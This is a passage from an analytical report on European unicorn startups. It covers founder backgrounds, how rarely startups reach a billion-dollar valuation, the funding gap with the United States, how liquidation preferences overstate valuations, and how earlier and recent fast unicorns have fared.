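A founder may have worked at another unicorn first. Taavet Hinrikus joined Skype in 2003 as its first employee and later co-founded the payments company Wise. In *The billionaire pipeline* (Hogg, 2025), he recalls realising that Skype's co-founder Niklas Zennström was "an average person, just like me". Former Skype employees have started 31 companies, including the ride-hailing firm Bolt.

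Accel counts 322 "founder factories" among the region's 402 unicorns, including Skype. Former employees of these companies have founded 2,329 startups, or about seven per company. The total has risen quickly from the 1,450 that Axios (2023) reported for 248 unicorns, but it is cumulative, and more people leave unicorns every year. According to Hogg, about 55% of founders set up in the European city where they were first employed, which helps explain how a place as small as Tallinn became a technology hub.

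Nelis found that 60% of these startups had raised $1 million and a third had raised at least $10 million.

These figures show that people who leave unicorns often start companies and that many of those companies find investors, but not that working at a unicorn makes someone more likely to found a company or succeed with it. Unicorns employ many ambitious people who know technology, and some of them would have become founders wherever they had worked. Testing for an effect requires comparing them with similar people who worked elsewhere, and Accel's count doesn't include that comparison.

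*Europe's Growth Stage Founder Factories* (Klink, 2026) provides a comparison, though for a more modest milestone than a $1 billion valuation. Antler took 51,722 startups in the UK, Germany, France and the Nordic countries that had raised a seed round between 2010 and 2021, and checked how many went on to raise a Series A, depending on where their founders had worked.

| Where at least one founder had worked | Share that raised a Series A |
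|---|---|
| No venture-backed company | 23.0% |
| A startup still at the seed stage | 33.0% |
| Big Tech | 33.0% |
| A company that had reached Series A, B or C by the time they left | 44.5% |

Klink also reports that experience at a fully grown unicorn or a publicly traded technology company predicted success no better than experience at any other large company. This complicates the idea of a founder factory, because Accel counts every startup by a former Klarna employee, whether that person joined when Klarna had 30 staff or several thousand. In Antler's data, only experience at the smaller stage was associated with better results.

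Antler's comparison can't establish cause either, as Klink says. Capable people may cluster at companies that are doing well, and people who join small companies may be more willing to take risks. Investors decide who gets a Series A, so a higher Series A rate could mean that the companies are better or merely that investors like a certain kind of CV. All the seed rounds predate the generative AI boom, from a time when few startups resembled AMI Labs.

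### Why founders' backgrounds have changed

Accel's Zhenya Loginov credits the large campuses that technology companies have opened in London, Paris and Zurich, where a generation of engineers gained experience before starting their own companies. The 2024 study of generative AI startups supports this. Of the companies, 11.3% had a founder who had worked at Google, and another 5% had one from DeepMind, the Google-owned lab in London (Newsio, 2024).

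The comparison with the United States also fits the idea that Big Tech campuses supply founders. *The Era of Execution* says that half of American rocketship founders come from Big Tech, compared with 30% in Europe, where these companies have a smaller presence. But DeepMind has been in London for more than a decade, so the campuses explain a gradual increase better than a sudden one after 2023. Accel would need to show how many people worked at the campuses each year to distinguish whether they employed more engineers or their engineers became more likely to leave.

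A change of sector may explain more. Aksu points out that finance and consulting experience suited the fintech companies and online marketplaces of the previous boom, while AI, defence and cybersecurity companies need different skills. Fintech also used to be a major source of new founders. Axios reports that former employees of 70 fintech unicorns had started 423 companies, which it gives as 35% of the total. That percentage is based on the 1,200 startups in an earlier edition; 423 is 29% of the newer total of 1,450.

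The share of founders whose previous employer was in the same industry as their unicorn has also risen, from just over 20% in the mid-2010s to around 40%, according to Aksu.

A rough calculation with Antler's two types shows that the mix of companies could account for the rise in doctorates by itself. If 10% of jet founders and 38.5% of juggernaut founders have PhDs, a group with 28% juggernaut founders has an overall share of

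0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 38.5% ≈ 18%

which is Accel's figure for recent unicorns. The earlier 9% is close to the rate for jets alone. So the share could double without any change in who founds each type of company. The same method works less well for Big Tech. With no such founders at jets and 35% at juggernauts, reaching 23% would require about two thirds of founders to be at juggernauts, which leaves more room for the campuses and for investors' preferences.

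Investors decide which companies become unicorns, so their preferences affect who founds them. They valued AMI and Ineffable mainly on their founders' records. If investors now favour research careers, more researchers will found unicorns, even if their companies are no better than other people's. According to Newsio, 25% of the 221 startups in the 2024 study had founders with Big Tech experience, but among the 40 best-funded startups the share was 38%, or 15 companies instead of the expected ten. Some of the gap probably arises because former Big Tech researchers choose expensive projects, such as training their own AI models.

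Investors have changed their view of a good background before. An older analysis covered by Startups Magazine found that European founders with PhDs and MBAs raised more money, and described a job at a prestigious consulting firm as "worth its weight in gold" for fundraising. Klink argues that investors now overrate Google in much the same way. Antler has an interest in this argument, since it backs people before they have a product and competes with firms that look for famous employers on a CV, but its figures of 33.0% for Big Tech and 44.5% for growing startups do support it.

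### Women among the founders

Founders' careers and degrees have changed, but few founders are women. Antler's *The Anatomy of Greatness* found that women made up 6% of 3,512 unicorn founders worldwide. *The Era of Execution* found in 2025 that only one founder of a European AI unicorn was a woman, and that the region had not produced another in the previous five years.

The share of women founders is extremely low across unicorns of every kind, so such a low number in AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI is worse than other sectors. If Europe's recent AI unicorns had 30 founders between them, a 6% share would mean one or two women on average, and none about one time in six.

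Women who found AI companies also raise far less money unless they have male co-founders. BCG (2025) found that AI startups with mixed founding teams raised €16 million on average, nearly as much as all-male teams, while all-female teams raised €1 million. More than 60% of the AI startups that women founded had mixed teams, compared with 47% across all sectors. The gap between typical companies may be smaller than sixteenfold, because a few very large rounds can greatly increase an average.

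## How rare a billion-dollar valuation is among European startups

Most founders, whatever their background, never come close to a $1 billion valuation. Roughly one in 80 European startups that raise a seed round reaches that valuation. About one in 900 of all startups in the European Union is a unicorn today.

The one-in-80 figure comes from State of European Tech (2020), the annual report by the investment firm Atomico. Dealroom followed 1,064 European companies from their seed rounds, and 13 of them (1.2%) reached $1 billion. Because so few did, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7% to 2.1%.

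The lower figure comes from *Innovative Ecosystem of the European Union 2025* (2026), a summary on the Spanish government website one.gob.es, which counts 140,000 startups and 151 unicorns. The figure doesn't measure the share of startups that eventually become unicorns, because some may do so later and many failed startups are no longer counted. The count also probably includes many companies that never raised a seed round, and it leaves out the United Kingdom, which has more unicorns than any EU country.

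The chance of becoming a fast unicorn is lower still. If 1.2% of seed-funded startups reach $1 billion and a fifth of those do it within two years, the chance is 0.24%, or about one in 400. This estimate is rough because it combines an older success rate with a recent share of fast unicorns.

### The OECD's 190,000 startups

The largest study of the question is *Which start-ups achieve scale?* (2026), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research. It covers startups founded in the EU and the United States between 2000 and 2025. *Europe's startup funding gap grows after the early rounds* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the sample at about 190,000 "innovative" startups.

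The OECD looks at "growth-oriented firms," which have raised at least $50 million, and "rising superstars," which have passed a valuation of $1 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Europe's Smallest Listed Firms Face Higher Implied Capital Costs* (2026), a superstar can reach that valuation while private or when it lists on a stock market, so the group is broader than unicorns in the strict sense.

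Another dataset suggests how small the superstar group is. The consulting firm PwC used Dealroom's data to count more than 3,000 companies worldwide that had ever been worth $1 billion. The Next Web's *Netherlands a rare bright spot as EU struggles* (2025) reports that 55% of them were American and 9% were from the EU. Together that is about 1,900 companies, or 1% of 190,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the OECD and PwC may disagree about individual companies.

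Any such percentage depends on which companies count as startups. *The OECD Start-ups Database* describes a much larger set of nearly 4.5 million startups worldwide. A looser definition than "innovative" would add many companies but hardly any unicorns, so the share would fall.

The database is also incomplete for recent years because startups enter it late, according to IO+'s *OECD launches startup database tracking 4.5 million companies* (2026). This could make the newest startups look more successful than they are, because a company that raises $1 billion gets noticed at once while an ordinary one may take years to appear.

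### If one in five startups really got there

Atomico's survey found 28 new unicorns in 2025. The EU had about 141,000 startups and high-growth companies that year, according to *Startups europeias escalam menos, mas rendem mais* (Botelho, 2026), an article on the latest report from the European Startup Nations Alliance (ESNA). If the whole group is replaced once a decade, about 14,000 startups begin each year. If one in five of those became unicorns, there would be about 2,800 new unicorns a year, roughly 100 times the number Atomico found.

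Even at exactly $1 billion each, 2,800 new unicorns a year would be worth $2.8 trillion. In *Priorities for European Startups and Scaleups* (2026), BusinessEurope, a confederation of national business federations, values Europe's entire technology sector at around $4 trillion. The new unicorns would match that in less than a year and a half.

The once-a-decade assumption is a guess, but starting from the number of founders gives a similar result. *Startup, il 2026 è da record* (Mannelli, 2026), an article about Europe's founders, reports that 40,000 people will have helped found a technology company in 2026. If that figure is for Europe and each company has two founders, that makes 20,000 new companies, and a fifth of them would be 4,000 unicorns.

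One in five is a realistic share of startups to reach milestones much easier than a billion-dollar valuation. IO+'s *Only 1 in 5 Dutch startups becomes a scale-up, TNO finds* (2026) reports that share for Dutch startups becoming scale-ups, based on research by the Dutch institute TNO. One in five also used to be a realistic share for raising a Series A.

| Milestone | Startups counted | Share | Reported by |
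|---|---|---|---|
| Raised a Series A | European, seed round in 2008–2019 | 23.3% | Tech.eu |
| Became a scale-up | Dutch | 20% | IO+ |
| Raised a Series A by September 2026 | European, seed round in 2023 | 9.3% | Tech.eu |
| Reached $1 billion | European, seed-funded | 1.2% | State of European Tech |
| Reached "scale" | EU | 1.1% | Botelho |
| Was a unicorn in 2025 | EU | 0.11% | one.gob.es |

TNO and ESNA evidently define scale very differently. ESNA's 1.1% would amount to about 1,550 companies, ten times the number of EU unicorns, so its threshold must also be well below $1 billion.

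### From seed to Series A

Most startups drop out early, according to Antler's analysis of 81,055 European funding rounds. Only 23.3% of those that raised a seed round between 2008 and 2019 went on to raise a Series A. The share was 13.1% for seed rounds in 2022 and 9.3% for those in 2023. Tech.eu concludes that fewer than one in ten European startups "ever" makes it to Series A.

"Ever" is too strong because, by September 2026, a company that raised its seed round in 2023 had had about three years to find Series A investors, while the older group had had more than six. Tech.eu doesn't say whether Antler tracked every group for the same number of years. If it didn't, some of the fall comes from truncation, which also affects Antler's average time to $1 billion.

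The shorter time that startups from 2023 have had to raise a Series A probably can't explain the whole drop from 23.3% to 9.3%. For them to match the old rate, 60% of their eventual Series A rounds would have to take more than about three years. That would be very slow, since a seed round usually pays for a year or two of work. If three quarters of Series A rounds happen within three years, the 9.3% would rise to about 12%, which is still only about half the old rate.

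The number of Series A deals provides a check that doesn't depend on waiting time. It has fallen 45% since 2021, the peak of the boom, but in 2025 it was still 5% higher than in 2016. Pre-seed funding rose 197% over the same nine years. So the falling rate partly reflects more young startups competing for about as many Series A rounds as a decade ago.

How much this reduces a startup's chance of reaching $1 billion depends on which companies no longer raise a Series A. If 23.3% of seed-funded startups raise a Series A and 1.2% become unicorns, about one in 19 Series A companies reaches $1 billion. At the same odds, a Series A rate of 9.3% would cut a seed-funded startup's overall chance from one in 80 to about one in 200. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because investors who fund fewer companies will try to choose the best ones.

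Antler seems to agree. It estimates that returning to the old rate would cost $2.74 billion and produce three more unicorns a year. If that cost is annual and an average Series A is $10 million, the money would fund 274 rounds, and only about one in 90 of the extra companies would become a unicorn.

Antler also looked for startups that investors should have backed. The two best predictors of a Series A were a seed round of $2 million to $5 million and a founder who had worked at a scaling startup. Antler found 27 companies with seed rounds in 2021 or 2022 that met both conditions and hadn't raised a Series A. That is few for two years of European seed rounds, although strict criteria will miss some good companies.

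### An early-stage crisis during a unicorn boom

Antler blames the fall on a shortage of investors. Since 2022, the number making pre-seed and seed investments has dropped by 42%, the number making Series A investments by 44.7%, and the number of growth-stage investors, who invest in later rounds, by 30%. Among new investors, the number backing early-stage startups has fallen by 45.2%, while the number backing growth-stage companies has hardly changed.

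Some of this is probably a return to normal after the boom, when many people tried startup investing for the first time. Antler also has a financial interest in the diagnosis, since the companies it backs need other investors to fund their next rounds.

A shortage of early funding can coexist with a record number of unicorns because its effects take years to show. Unicorns have historically taken an average of about seven years to reach a $1 billion valuation, so a company that gets there in 2026 at that pace was founded around 2019. Many such companies raised their seed rounds when it was much easier to go on to raise a Series A. The 2023 slump would reduce the number of unicorns growing at the average pace only around 2030.

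The fastest companies can avoid the Series A bottleneck, as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence did by becoming unicorns in their seed rounds. Antler says the $2.74 billion equals 10% of the money Europe's rocketships have raised. That implies a total of about $27 billion for 33 companies, or an average of about $830 million each.

Antler and the OECD draw different conclusions about startup funding in Europe, but they also make different comparisons. Antler compares Europe today with Europe a few years ago, and says it has fixed its growth funding but broken its early funding. The OECD compares the EU with the United States over 25 years, and finds that early funding is broadly similar but a gap opens at later stages. European startups could easily have both less early funding than in 2021 and less late funding than their American competitors.

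The word "fixed" is still hard to justify with evidence from only 33 companies. Antler finds that 43% of them are in London, which is outside the area the OECD studied.

### A few companies get much of the money

Investment in European startups has risen to $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026), which covers Atomico's latest annual report, published in November 2026. Atomico warns that the concentration of capital is a challenge for startups.

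PitchBook's figures for the first half of the year are consistent with this. European unicorns raised €15.5 billion in 47 deals, an average of €330 million per deal, while the total number of venture deals in the region fell.

November 2026 is an extreme example. According to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026), the number of deals fell, and funding rose mainly because of a $5 billion Series C for Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. At $1.15 to the euro, that round was worth about €4.3 billion, more than a third of the month's total. Without it, funding would have been only moderately higher than in October.

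Funding is also concentrated in a few countries. Tech.eu's *AI* (2026) reports that companies in the UK, France and Germany dominated AI funding in the first half of 2026, again because of large rounds. A record year for European technology therefore gives a startup in Portugal little reason to expect that its next round will be easier.

### Compared with the United States

The fastest companies in the two regions take similar amounts of time to reach $1 billion. Antler's 2025 averages for recent unicorns were 1.6 years in one region and two years in the other, a gap of less than five months. Europe's group had only 14 companies, so a few unusually fast or slow ones could account for the difference.

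The gap in numbers is far larger. Grace-Curran reports that PitchBook counted 853 unicorns in the United States and 53 in the UK at the end of March 2026. Europe as a whole had 175 at the end of June, about one for every five in the United States.

American unicorns are also worth more on average. PwC values its 3,000 companies at $27 trillion in total, with 75% of that in the United States and 4% in the EU. Dividing by the number of companies in each region gives an average of about $12 billion in the United States and $4 billion in the EU. A few very large companies raise the American average a lot, so typical companies probably differ less.

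Prices for smaller companies are also lower in Europe. In 2025, Europe had 37% of the world's exits but only 11% of their value, according to Startup Genome's *Europe's Startup Ecosystem*. About three quarters of European exits brought in less than $68 million, which is slightly below the median exit in North America.

Europe's largest funding rounds are much smaller than those in the United States. *The start-up challenge in Europe* (Klement, 2026), written before the Isomorphic deal, lists a $3.5 billion round for Mistral as Europe's largest ever. It would rank 19th in the United States. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 50% more than Atomico's figure of $81 billion for all European startups. Together, that round, two by Anthropic and one by xAI brought the three American companies $237 billion in one year.

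The OECD finds the same pattern among its rising superstars. EconoTimes reports that a small number of very large deals account for much of the funding gap between the regions. Most American startups don't get those deals either, which matters to a founder deciding where to start a company.

In the 2020 analysis, State of European Tech reported that seed-funded startups in Europe and the United States had an equal chance of reaching $1 billion. The United States has many more unicorns, which would fit with that finding if it also has more seed-funded startups. But by ESNA's figures, 1.1% of startups reach scale in the EU, compared with 3.9% in the United States. ESNA counts startups of all kinds, so one explanation that fits both results is that a smaller share of European startups raises a seed round.

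### Why fewer European startups grow large

The OECD doesn't think Europe is short of inventions. *Which start-ups achieve scale?* links the differences to when and how companies turn inventions into products, how much late-stage money is available, and whether companies can bring in experienced managers and make acquisitions. The OECD's *Why Europe produces far fewer billion-dollar start-ups* (2026) adds Europe's division into many national markets to these factors.

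Among startups with patents, those in the EU took about 1.5 years longer than American ones to reach scale after their first patent filing. Klement reads the OECD's charts as showing that about 40% of the EU companies took more than seven years. Companies grew faster if they had experienced founders or hired a finance chief from outside early on. But, as Nordqvist notes, this doesn't establish that hiring one causes growth. A company that is already growing quickly has more need of a finance chief and can afford one sooner.

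Funding for American and European superstars diverges about five or six years after launch, according to Klement. Fast unicorns reach a $1 billion valuation long before then. Europe could therefore produce more of them without addressing the gap that the OECD describes, which mostly affects companies growing at an ordinary pace. Fast unicorns may still face that gap later, when they need tens of billions to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

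*The Value Gap* (Becker, Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026), a study of listed companies in Europe and the United States, supports the explanation about divided markets. The size of European companies is strongly correlated with the size of their home country's economy, whereas the size of American companies is unrelated to the size of their home state's economy. A Belgian company apparently can't yet treat Europe as its home market the way an Ohio company can treat the whole United States. Companies whose software sells worldwide from the first day may escape this problem more easily than banks or drone makers.

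Becker and colleagues also find that small listed companies in Europe face particularly expensive capital and don't make up for it by borrowing. They didn't study private startups, so this is only indirect evidence about unicorns. A few huge deals account for much of the OECD's funding gap, but the gap between listed companies is spread across many firms.

More money would probably help Europe produce more unicorns, but perhaps not as much as its supporters hope. The European Investment Bank's *The scale-up gap* (2024) found that EU companies at the scale-up stage raise half as much capital as their Silicon Valley peers. The bank's group has since announced a programme that aims to raise up to €15 billion for large investment funds and attract up to €80 billion in total investment. SwissCore's *Unicorns and lower-valued startups in Europe* describes a study by the European Commission's Joint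 Research Centre that compared unicorns with less valuable startups among 16,004 venture-backed companies. The study challenges the assumption that venture capital alone can produce more unicorns.

### Is the gap closing?

Optimists, including Dealroom's founder, Yoram Wijngaarde, say Europe is catching up. The number of EU unicorns rose from 45 in 2020 to 151 in 2025, although the number of startups fell by 9%. BusinessEurope says the value of European technology has grown from under $1 trillion to about $4 trillion in a decade, and that 60% more people started companies in 2025 than in 2023. *Scaling needs scale*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, reports that the number of EU startups and scale-ups has grown four- to eightfold in a decade, depending on the stage.

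A European Commission scoreboard came with a statement that the gap with global leaders is closing, but at least one number in EUbusiness's summary of it needs checking. The summary gives Sweden 409 unicorns per million inhabitants. Sweden has more than ten million people, so that rate would mean over 4,000 unicorns, but the count on one.gob.es is 23.

More seriously, growth in Europe doesn't close the gap with the United States if the United States grows as fast. If Europe went from $1 trillion to $4 trillion while the United States went from $4 trillion to $16 trillion, both would have quadrupled, but the difference would have widened from $3 trillion to $12 trillion. To make their case, the optimists need figures that compare the two regions over time.

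Figures on funding and value mostly favor North American startups over European ones. GEN's *GSER 2026* (2026), a global survey of startup regions, finds that North America's share of late-stage funding has risen from 56% to 64%. The value of North America's startup sector grew by 51% in the latest edition, compared with 33% for the world as a whole, so the other regions must have grown by less than 33% on average. The imbalance is even greater in AI, where North American startups received 73% of the world's early-stage funding and 86% of its late-stage funding, according to Startup Genome.

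The values of American and European listed companies have been diverging for longer. Becker and colleagues calculate that the American stock market was worth a third more than Europe's in 2008 and more than four times as much in 2023. European market value grew from 43% to 63% of GDP, while American market value grew from 78% to 177%.

The number of new unicorns better supports the optimists' view that Europe is catching up. Europe had 13 new unicorns in 2024 and 28 in 2025, while PitchBook counted 132 and 197 worldwide, so Europe's share rose from about 10% to 14%. However, the European and worldwide counts come from different databases, and two years are too few to establish a trend. Europe's share of new unicorns could also rise while it falls further behind in the value of its startups, because a company valued at $1 billion and one valued at $852 billion each add one to the count.

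## Whether the valuations last

A unicorn's valuation can be too high from the start, because the investors who agree to it usually buy better shares than everyone else holds. It can also go out of date, since databases keep it until someone buys shares at a new price.

### Why the newest shares are worth more

New investors' shares usually carry a liquidation preference, which pays them back first in a sale or closure. Take the company from the start, which had 80 million shares and sold 20 million new ones at $10 each, for a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Suppose the new shares have the most common kind of preference, "1x non-participating". If someone buys the company, the new investors can either take back their $200 million or convert to ordinary shares and take 20% of the price. At a sale price of X million dollars, they receive

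max(min(200, X), 0.2 × X)

| Sale price | New investors get | Everyone else gets | Per new share | Per ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $15 | $15 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | $10 | $10 |
| $600 million | $200 million | $400 million | $10 | $5 |
| $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | $10 | $2.50 |
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | $10 | $0 |

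The $400 million sale price is 60% below the company's last valuation. The new investors lose nothing, while the founders and employees get 75% less per share than that valuation implied.

A new share never pays less than an ordinary one and sometimes pays much more, so it is worth more on the day of the funding round. The post-money valuation still counts all 100 million shares at $10 each. The difference matters less for companies that do well, because the new shares normally convert to ordinary ones in a stock market listing and lose their preference.

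### How large the overstatement is

The best-known estimate comes from Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*. They studied 135 American unicorns using the legal filings that set out the rights of each class of shares. The average company had eight classes.

They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their shares. They then used a model borrowed from option pricing to estimate what the whole company would be worth at that price, given what those shares might pay in a sale, a listing or a closure. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above this fair value. At that rate, a company with a reported valuation of $1 billion is worth about $676 million. The median overstatement was 37%, and 65 of the 135 companies had a fair value below $1 billion.

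The size of the overstatement depends on the terms the investors negotiated. In the 2017 version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev calculated the overstatement for a hypothetical company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion valuation.

| What the new investors get | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| Their money back in a sale (the standard terms) | 30% |
| The same, but ahead of all earlier investors | 36% |
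| 1.25 times their money back | 42% |
| Their money back plus a share of what is left ("participation") | 53% |
| A guarantee of breaking even in a stock market listing | 56% |
| Twice their money back | 94% |

A company can therefore report a higher valuation by offering investors better terms. Gornall and Strebulaev give the example of SpaceX, which raised money during the 2008 financial crisis after several failed launches. It promised the new investors twice their money back if the company was sold. Its reported valuation rose by 36%, while its value in the model fell by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulating the figure, since it may have needed to offer generous terms to raise money in a crisis. *The Unicorn Puzzle*, by Davydova, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, examines why the people who control startups give investors such privileges to obtain unicorn status.

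The payments company Square's stock market listing is one check on the model. In October 2014, Square's reported valuation was $6 billion and the model's estimate was $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later it went public at a price that valued it at $2.66 billion, not counting the money raised in the offering. By early 2018, 51 companies in the sample had listed, been sold or closed. Reported valuations had exceeded the model's estimates by an average of 113% in the fifth of these companies with the worst outcomes and 43% in the fifth with the best, although the three groups in between showed no clear trend.

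Changing the model's assumptions one at a time gives a median overstatement of between 23% and 48%. The assumption that a company's newest investors paid a fair price matters more, because the study doesn't test it. If they were too optimistic and overpaid, the company is worth even less than the model indicates.

Later research supports the main point. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (2021) extends the method to 19,000 companies and accounts for future rounds. It finds that the newest preferred shares are worth 56% more than ordinary ones on average. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) finds that American mutual funds holding older classes of startup shares reported them at 43% above the model's fair value, close to the price of the newest class. Even professional investors often seem to treat all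 of a startup's shares as equally valuable.

### What this means for Europe's fast unicorns

Most European deals give investors the mildest kind of liquidation preference. Orrick's *Deal Flow 6.0* (2026) covers more than 400 investments that the law firm's clients completed in Europe in 2025. The preference was 1x non-participating in 77% of deals, and fewer than 1% had participation. HSBC Innovation Banking's *Term Sheet Guide 2026* (2026) finds that participation became less common in the UK in 2025. The typical European overstatement may therefore be closer to 30% than to the American average of 48%, though Orrick's figures cover startups of all sizes and the largest rounds may have unusual terms.

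The four companies confirmed to have passed $1 billion within two years would remain unicorns even if their valuations were overstated by 48%. Lovable's first billion-dollar valuation would fall from $1.8 billion to about $1.2 billion, and AMI Labs' from $4.5 billion to about $3 billion. Harmattan AI, which may also belong to this fast group, is borderline. Its $1.4 billion valuation would fall to $1.08 billion if overstated by 30% and to $950 million if overstated by 48%.

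The overstatement also shrinks as investors buy a larger share of the company. In the 2017 model, on standard terms, it is 44% when they buy 1% of a $1 billion company and 14% when they buy 40%. AMI and Ineffable Intelligence each sold more than a fifth, so cash made up much of their valuation. The insurer Ominimo sold 1.4%, so on the same terms its overstatement would be near the top of that range.

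### Old prices and missing down rounds

A unicorn's valuation can go years without an update. Of 1,743 active unicorns in PitchBook's worldwide data at the end of June 2026, 47.6% had not raised money for more than two years, and 37.1% had not done so for more than three, according to Granda and colleagues. The companies that had gone more than two years without raising money tend to be smaller, and account for 22.2% of the total value, or about $1.8 trillion at their last known prices. The proportions in Europe may differ.

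Among the 245 unicorns that have fallen below $1 billion since 2016, the median company lost 67% of its peak valuation, falling to about $525 million. If the company in the earlier example sold for 67% below its valuation, its ordinary shares would lose 84%.

Down rounds, in which a company raises money at a lower valuation than before, seem to have become much rarer. PitchBook recorded six in the first half of 2026, compared with 31 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024.

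This is weak evidence of how unicorns in general are doing, because a company has a down round only if it raises money. Suppose that 60 of 100 unicorns have gained value and 40 have lost it, and that 35 of the 100 raise money in a given year, about the same proportion as in PitchBook's data. Companies that have lost value will avoid fundraising if they can, by cutting costs or living on their savings, and investors may turn down the rest. If 34 of the 35 are companies that gained value, the data will include only one down round, even though 40 companies are worth less than before.

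The count of fallen unicorns also leaves out fifteen companies that became unicorns in 2021 and lost their status when they were sold or listed, because PitchBook records them as exits. The count also depends on the method used. In the previous quarter's tracker, Granda and colleagues gave a total of 175. Six down rounds in half a year can't explain an increase of 70, so PitchBook must have changed its criteria or its data.

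PitchBook makes its own estimates of some companies' value, but mostly for those that have raised money recently. In the first quarter it had estimates for 629 unicorns, whose last round was a median of nine months old. It had none for the other 1,051, whose last known price was a median of more than four years old. Some of the estimates are far below the price investors last paid, even when that price is new. PitchBook values Amber Group at $2 million, compared with $3 billion in its last round. It valued the financial data company 9fin at 36% less than investors did on the day its round closed.

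The totals differ less than these examples suggest. In PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, American unicorns were worth $4.7 trillion at their last reported valuations and $4.4 trillion by PitchBook's estimates, a difference of 6%. A few very large companies with recent prices dominate both totals, so the difference could be much larger for the typical company.

Many of the venture funds that own dormant unicorns must return money to their backers between 2028 and 2031. Granda and colleagues expect this to force the companies to accept lower prices, be sold or close. They forecast net reductions of $500 billion to $1 trillion worldwide, starting in late 2027.

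### What happened to earlier fast unicorns

Before 2023, about 16 companies in Europe and Israel had reached $1 billion within two years, based on an estimate from Accel's percentages. Three of the most famous ended badly. The table also includes two that did well, because a list of only failures would be misleading. Cazoo and Skype are close to the two-year limit, so a database might classify either one differently.

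| Company | Reached $1 billion | Highest valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopin, online events, London | 2020, after about 17 months | $7.75 billion (2021) | Sold its events business in 2023 for $15 million, plus up to $35 million more |
| Gorillas, grocery delivery, Berlin | 2021, in under a year | About $3 billion (2021) | Its rival Getir took it over in 2022, reportedly for $1.2 billion |
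| Cazoo, online used-car sales, London | 2020, after about two years | About $7 billion at its 2021 listing | Collapsed into administration in 2024 |
| Wiz, cloud security, Israel | 2021, after just over a year | $32 billion | Google agreed in 2025 to buy it at that price |
| Skype, internet calls, Luxembourg and Tallinn | 2005, after about two years | $8.5 billion (2011) | eBay bought it for $2.6 billion, and Microsoft later paid $8.5 billion |

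The three failed companies all benefited from the pandemic, when people who couldn't meet, shop or visit a car dealer turned to online alternatives. Investors treated the surge in demand as permanent, but Hopin's customers went back to meeting in person. Gorillas and Cazoo also had expensive physical operations and large losses, which became a serious problem when investors grew cautious in 2022.

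These outcomes need some qualification. The $15 million bought only part of Hopin, which kept a video business called StreamYard. Getir paid the $1.2 billion for Gorillas mostly in its own shares, which soon lost much of their value, and Granda and colleagues describe the takeover as distressed. Getir left its European markets in 2024.

Wiz had a product that companies still needed after the pandemic. Skype, by contrast, would have looked like a failure in 2007, when eBay wrote off more than $1 billion of its investment in the company. Microsoft bought Skype four years later.

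Five well-known companies out of about 16 don't establish a failure rate, and Accel's list may not give a fair one either. If the list follows Dealroom's general definition, which keeps any company that was sold or listed for more than $1 billion, Gorillas and Cazoo still count as unicorns, but Hopin doesn't because it lost its value before any such exit. A study based on that list would then leave out a major European failure.

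### The fast unicorns since 2023

Of the four confirmed fast unicorns, two have been priced again, both at much higher valuations.

| Company | First valuation above $1 billion | Later valuations | Investors in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | $1.8 billion, July 2025 | $6.6 billion, December 2025 | Led by CapitalG and Menlo Ventures |
| | | $13.3 billion, August 2026 | Accel among others |
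| Mistral AI | €2 billion, December 2023 | €5.8 billion, June 2024 | Led by General Catalyst |
| | | €11.7 billion, September 2025 | Led by ASML |
| | | Above €20 billion by September 2026 | |
| AMI Labs | $4.5 billion, March 2026 | None known | |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $5.1 billion, April 2026 | None known | |

The latest valuation for Mistral comes from FW.MEDIA (2026), a French technology publication, which reports that the company reached it three years after its founding. It also reports that Nscale, a possible fast unicorn, moved into a different valuation category within months.

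Who led these rounds matters because an existing investor that agrees to a higher price also raises the reported value of the shares it already owns. A new lead investor has no shares to mark up and has a reason to bargain. The rounds led by CapitalG and ASML are therefore better evidence of a company's value than the one led by General Catalyst, which had already invested in Mistral in December 2023. But some of these investors have interests beyond the return on their shares. ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips, so it benefits from the growth of AI in general. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which supplies models to Lovable.

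There are no known sales, closures or down rounds among the four. No public count exists of how many of the other 13 or so companies in Accel's fast group have raised money again. The two successes are also the most likely to be visible, for the same reason that down rounds are rare.

Later rounds at higher prices are weaker evidence of lasting value than they seem. Hopin was valued at $2.1 billion in November 2020, $5.65 billion in March 2021 and $7.75 billion that August. Its valuation had almost quadrupled in nine months, but it sold its main business two years later.

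Most of the new group is also too young to judge. According to Granda and colleagues, the weakest unicorns of 2021 ran into trouble two to three years after reaching $1 billion. If the same delay applies, problems at companies that became unicorns in 2025 would appear in 2027 or 2028. Problems at the research labs could take longer to appear because the labs have so much cash. If AMI spends $300 million a year, its first round will last more than three years, so it can avoid a new valuation until 2029.

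### Is this group sturdier than the one from 2021?

Lovable and Mistral give some reason to think the valuations will last. Lovable's sales have grown almost as fast as its valuation, and its customers didn't come because of a lockdown. Mistral's valuation has risen in three later rounds over almost three years, a period that includes the weak market of 2024. The large cash reserves at AMI and Ineffable also protect them from having to raise money at a bad time, which hurt many companies in 2022 and 2023.

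However, the 2021 unicorns are easy to outperform. PitchBook counts 473 that are still active, and more than three quarters of them were last valued before 2023. Nobody knows how badly the group has done, because so few have been valued since.

The new group also depends heavily on AI, so a loss of confidence in the technology would affect Lovable, Mistral, AMI and Ineffable at the same time. AI companies received 61.3% of the money invested in European startups in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook. The unicorns of 2021 were spread across deliveries, finance, software and other industries, although they all relied on cheap money.

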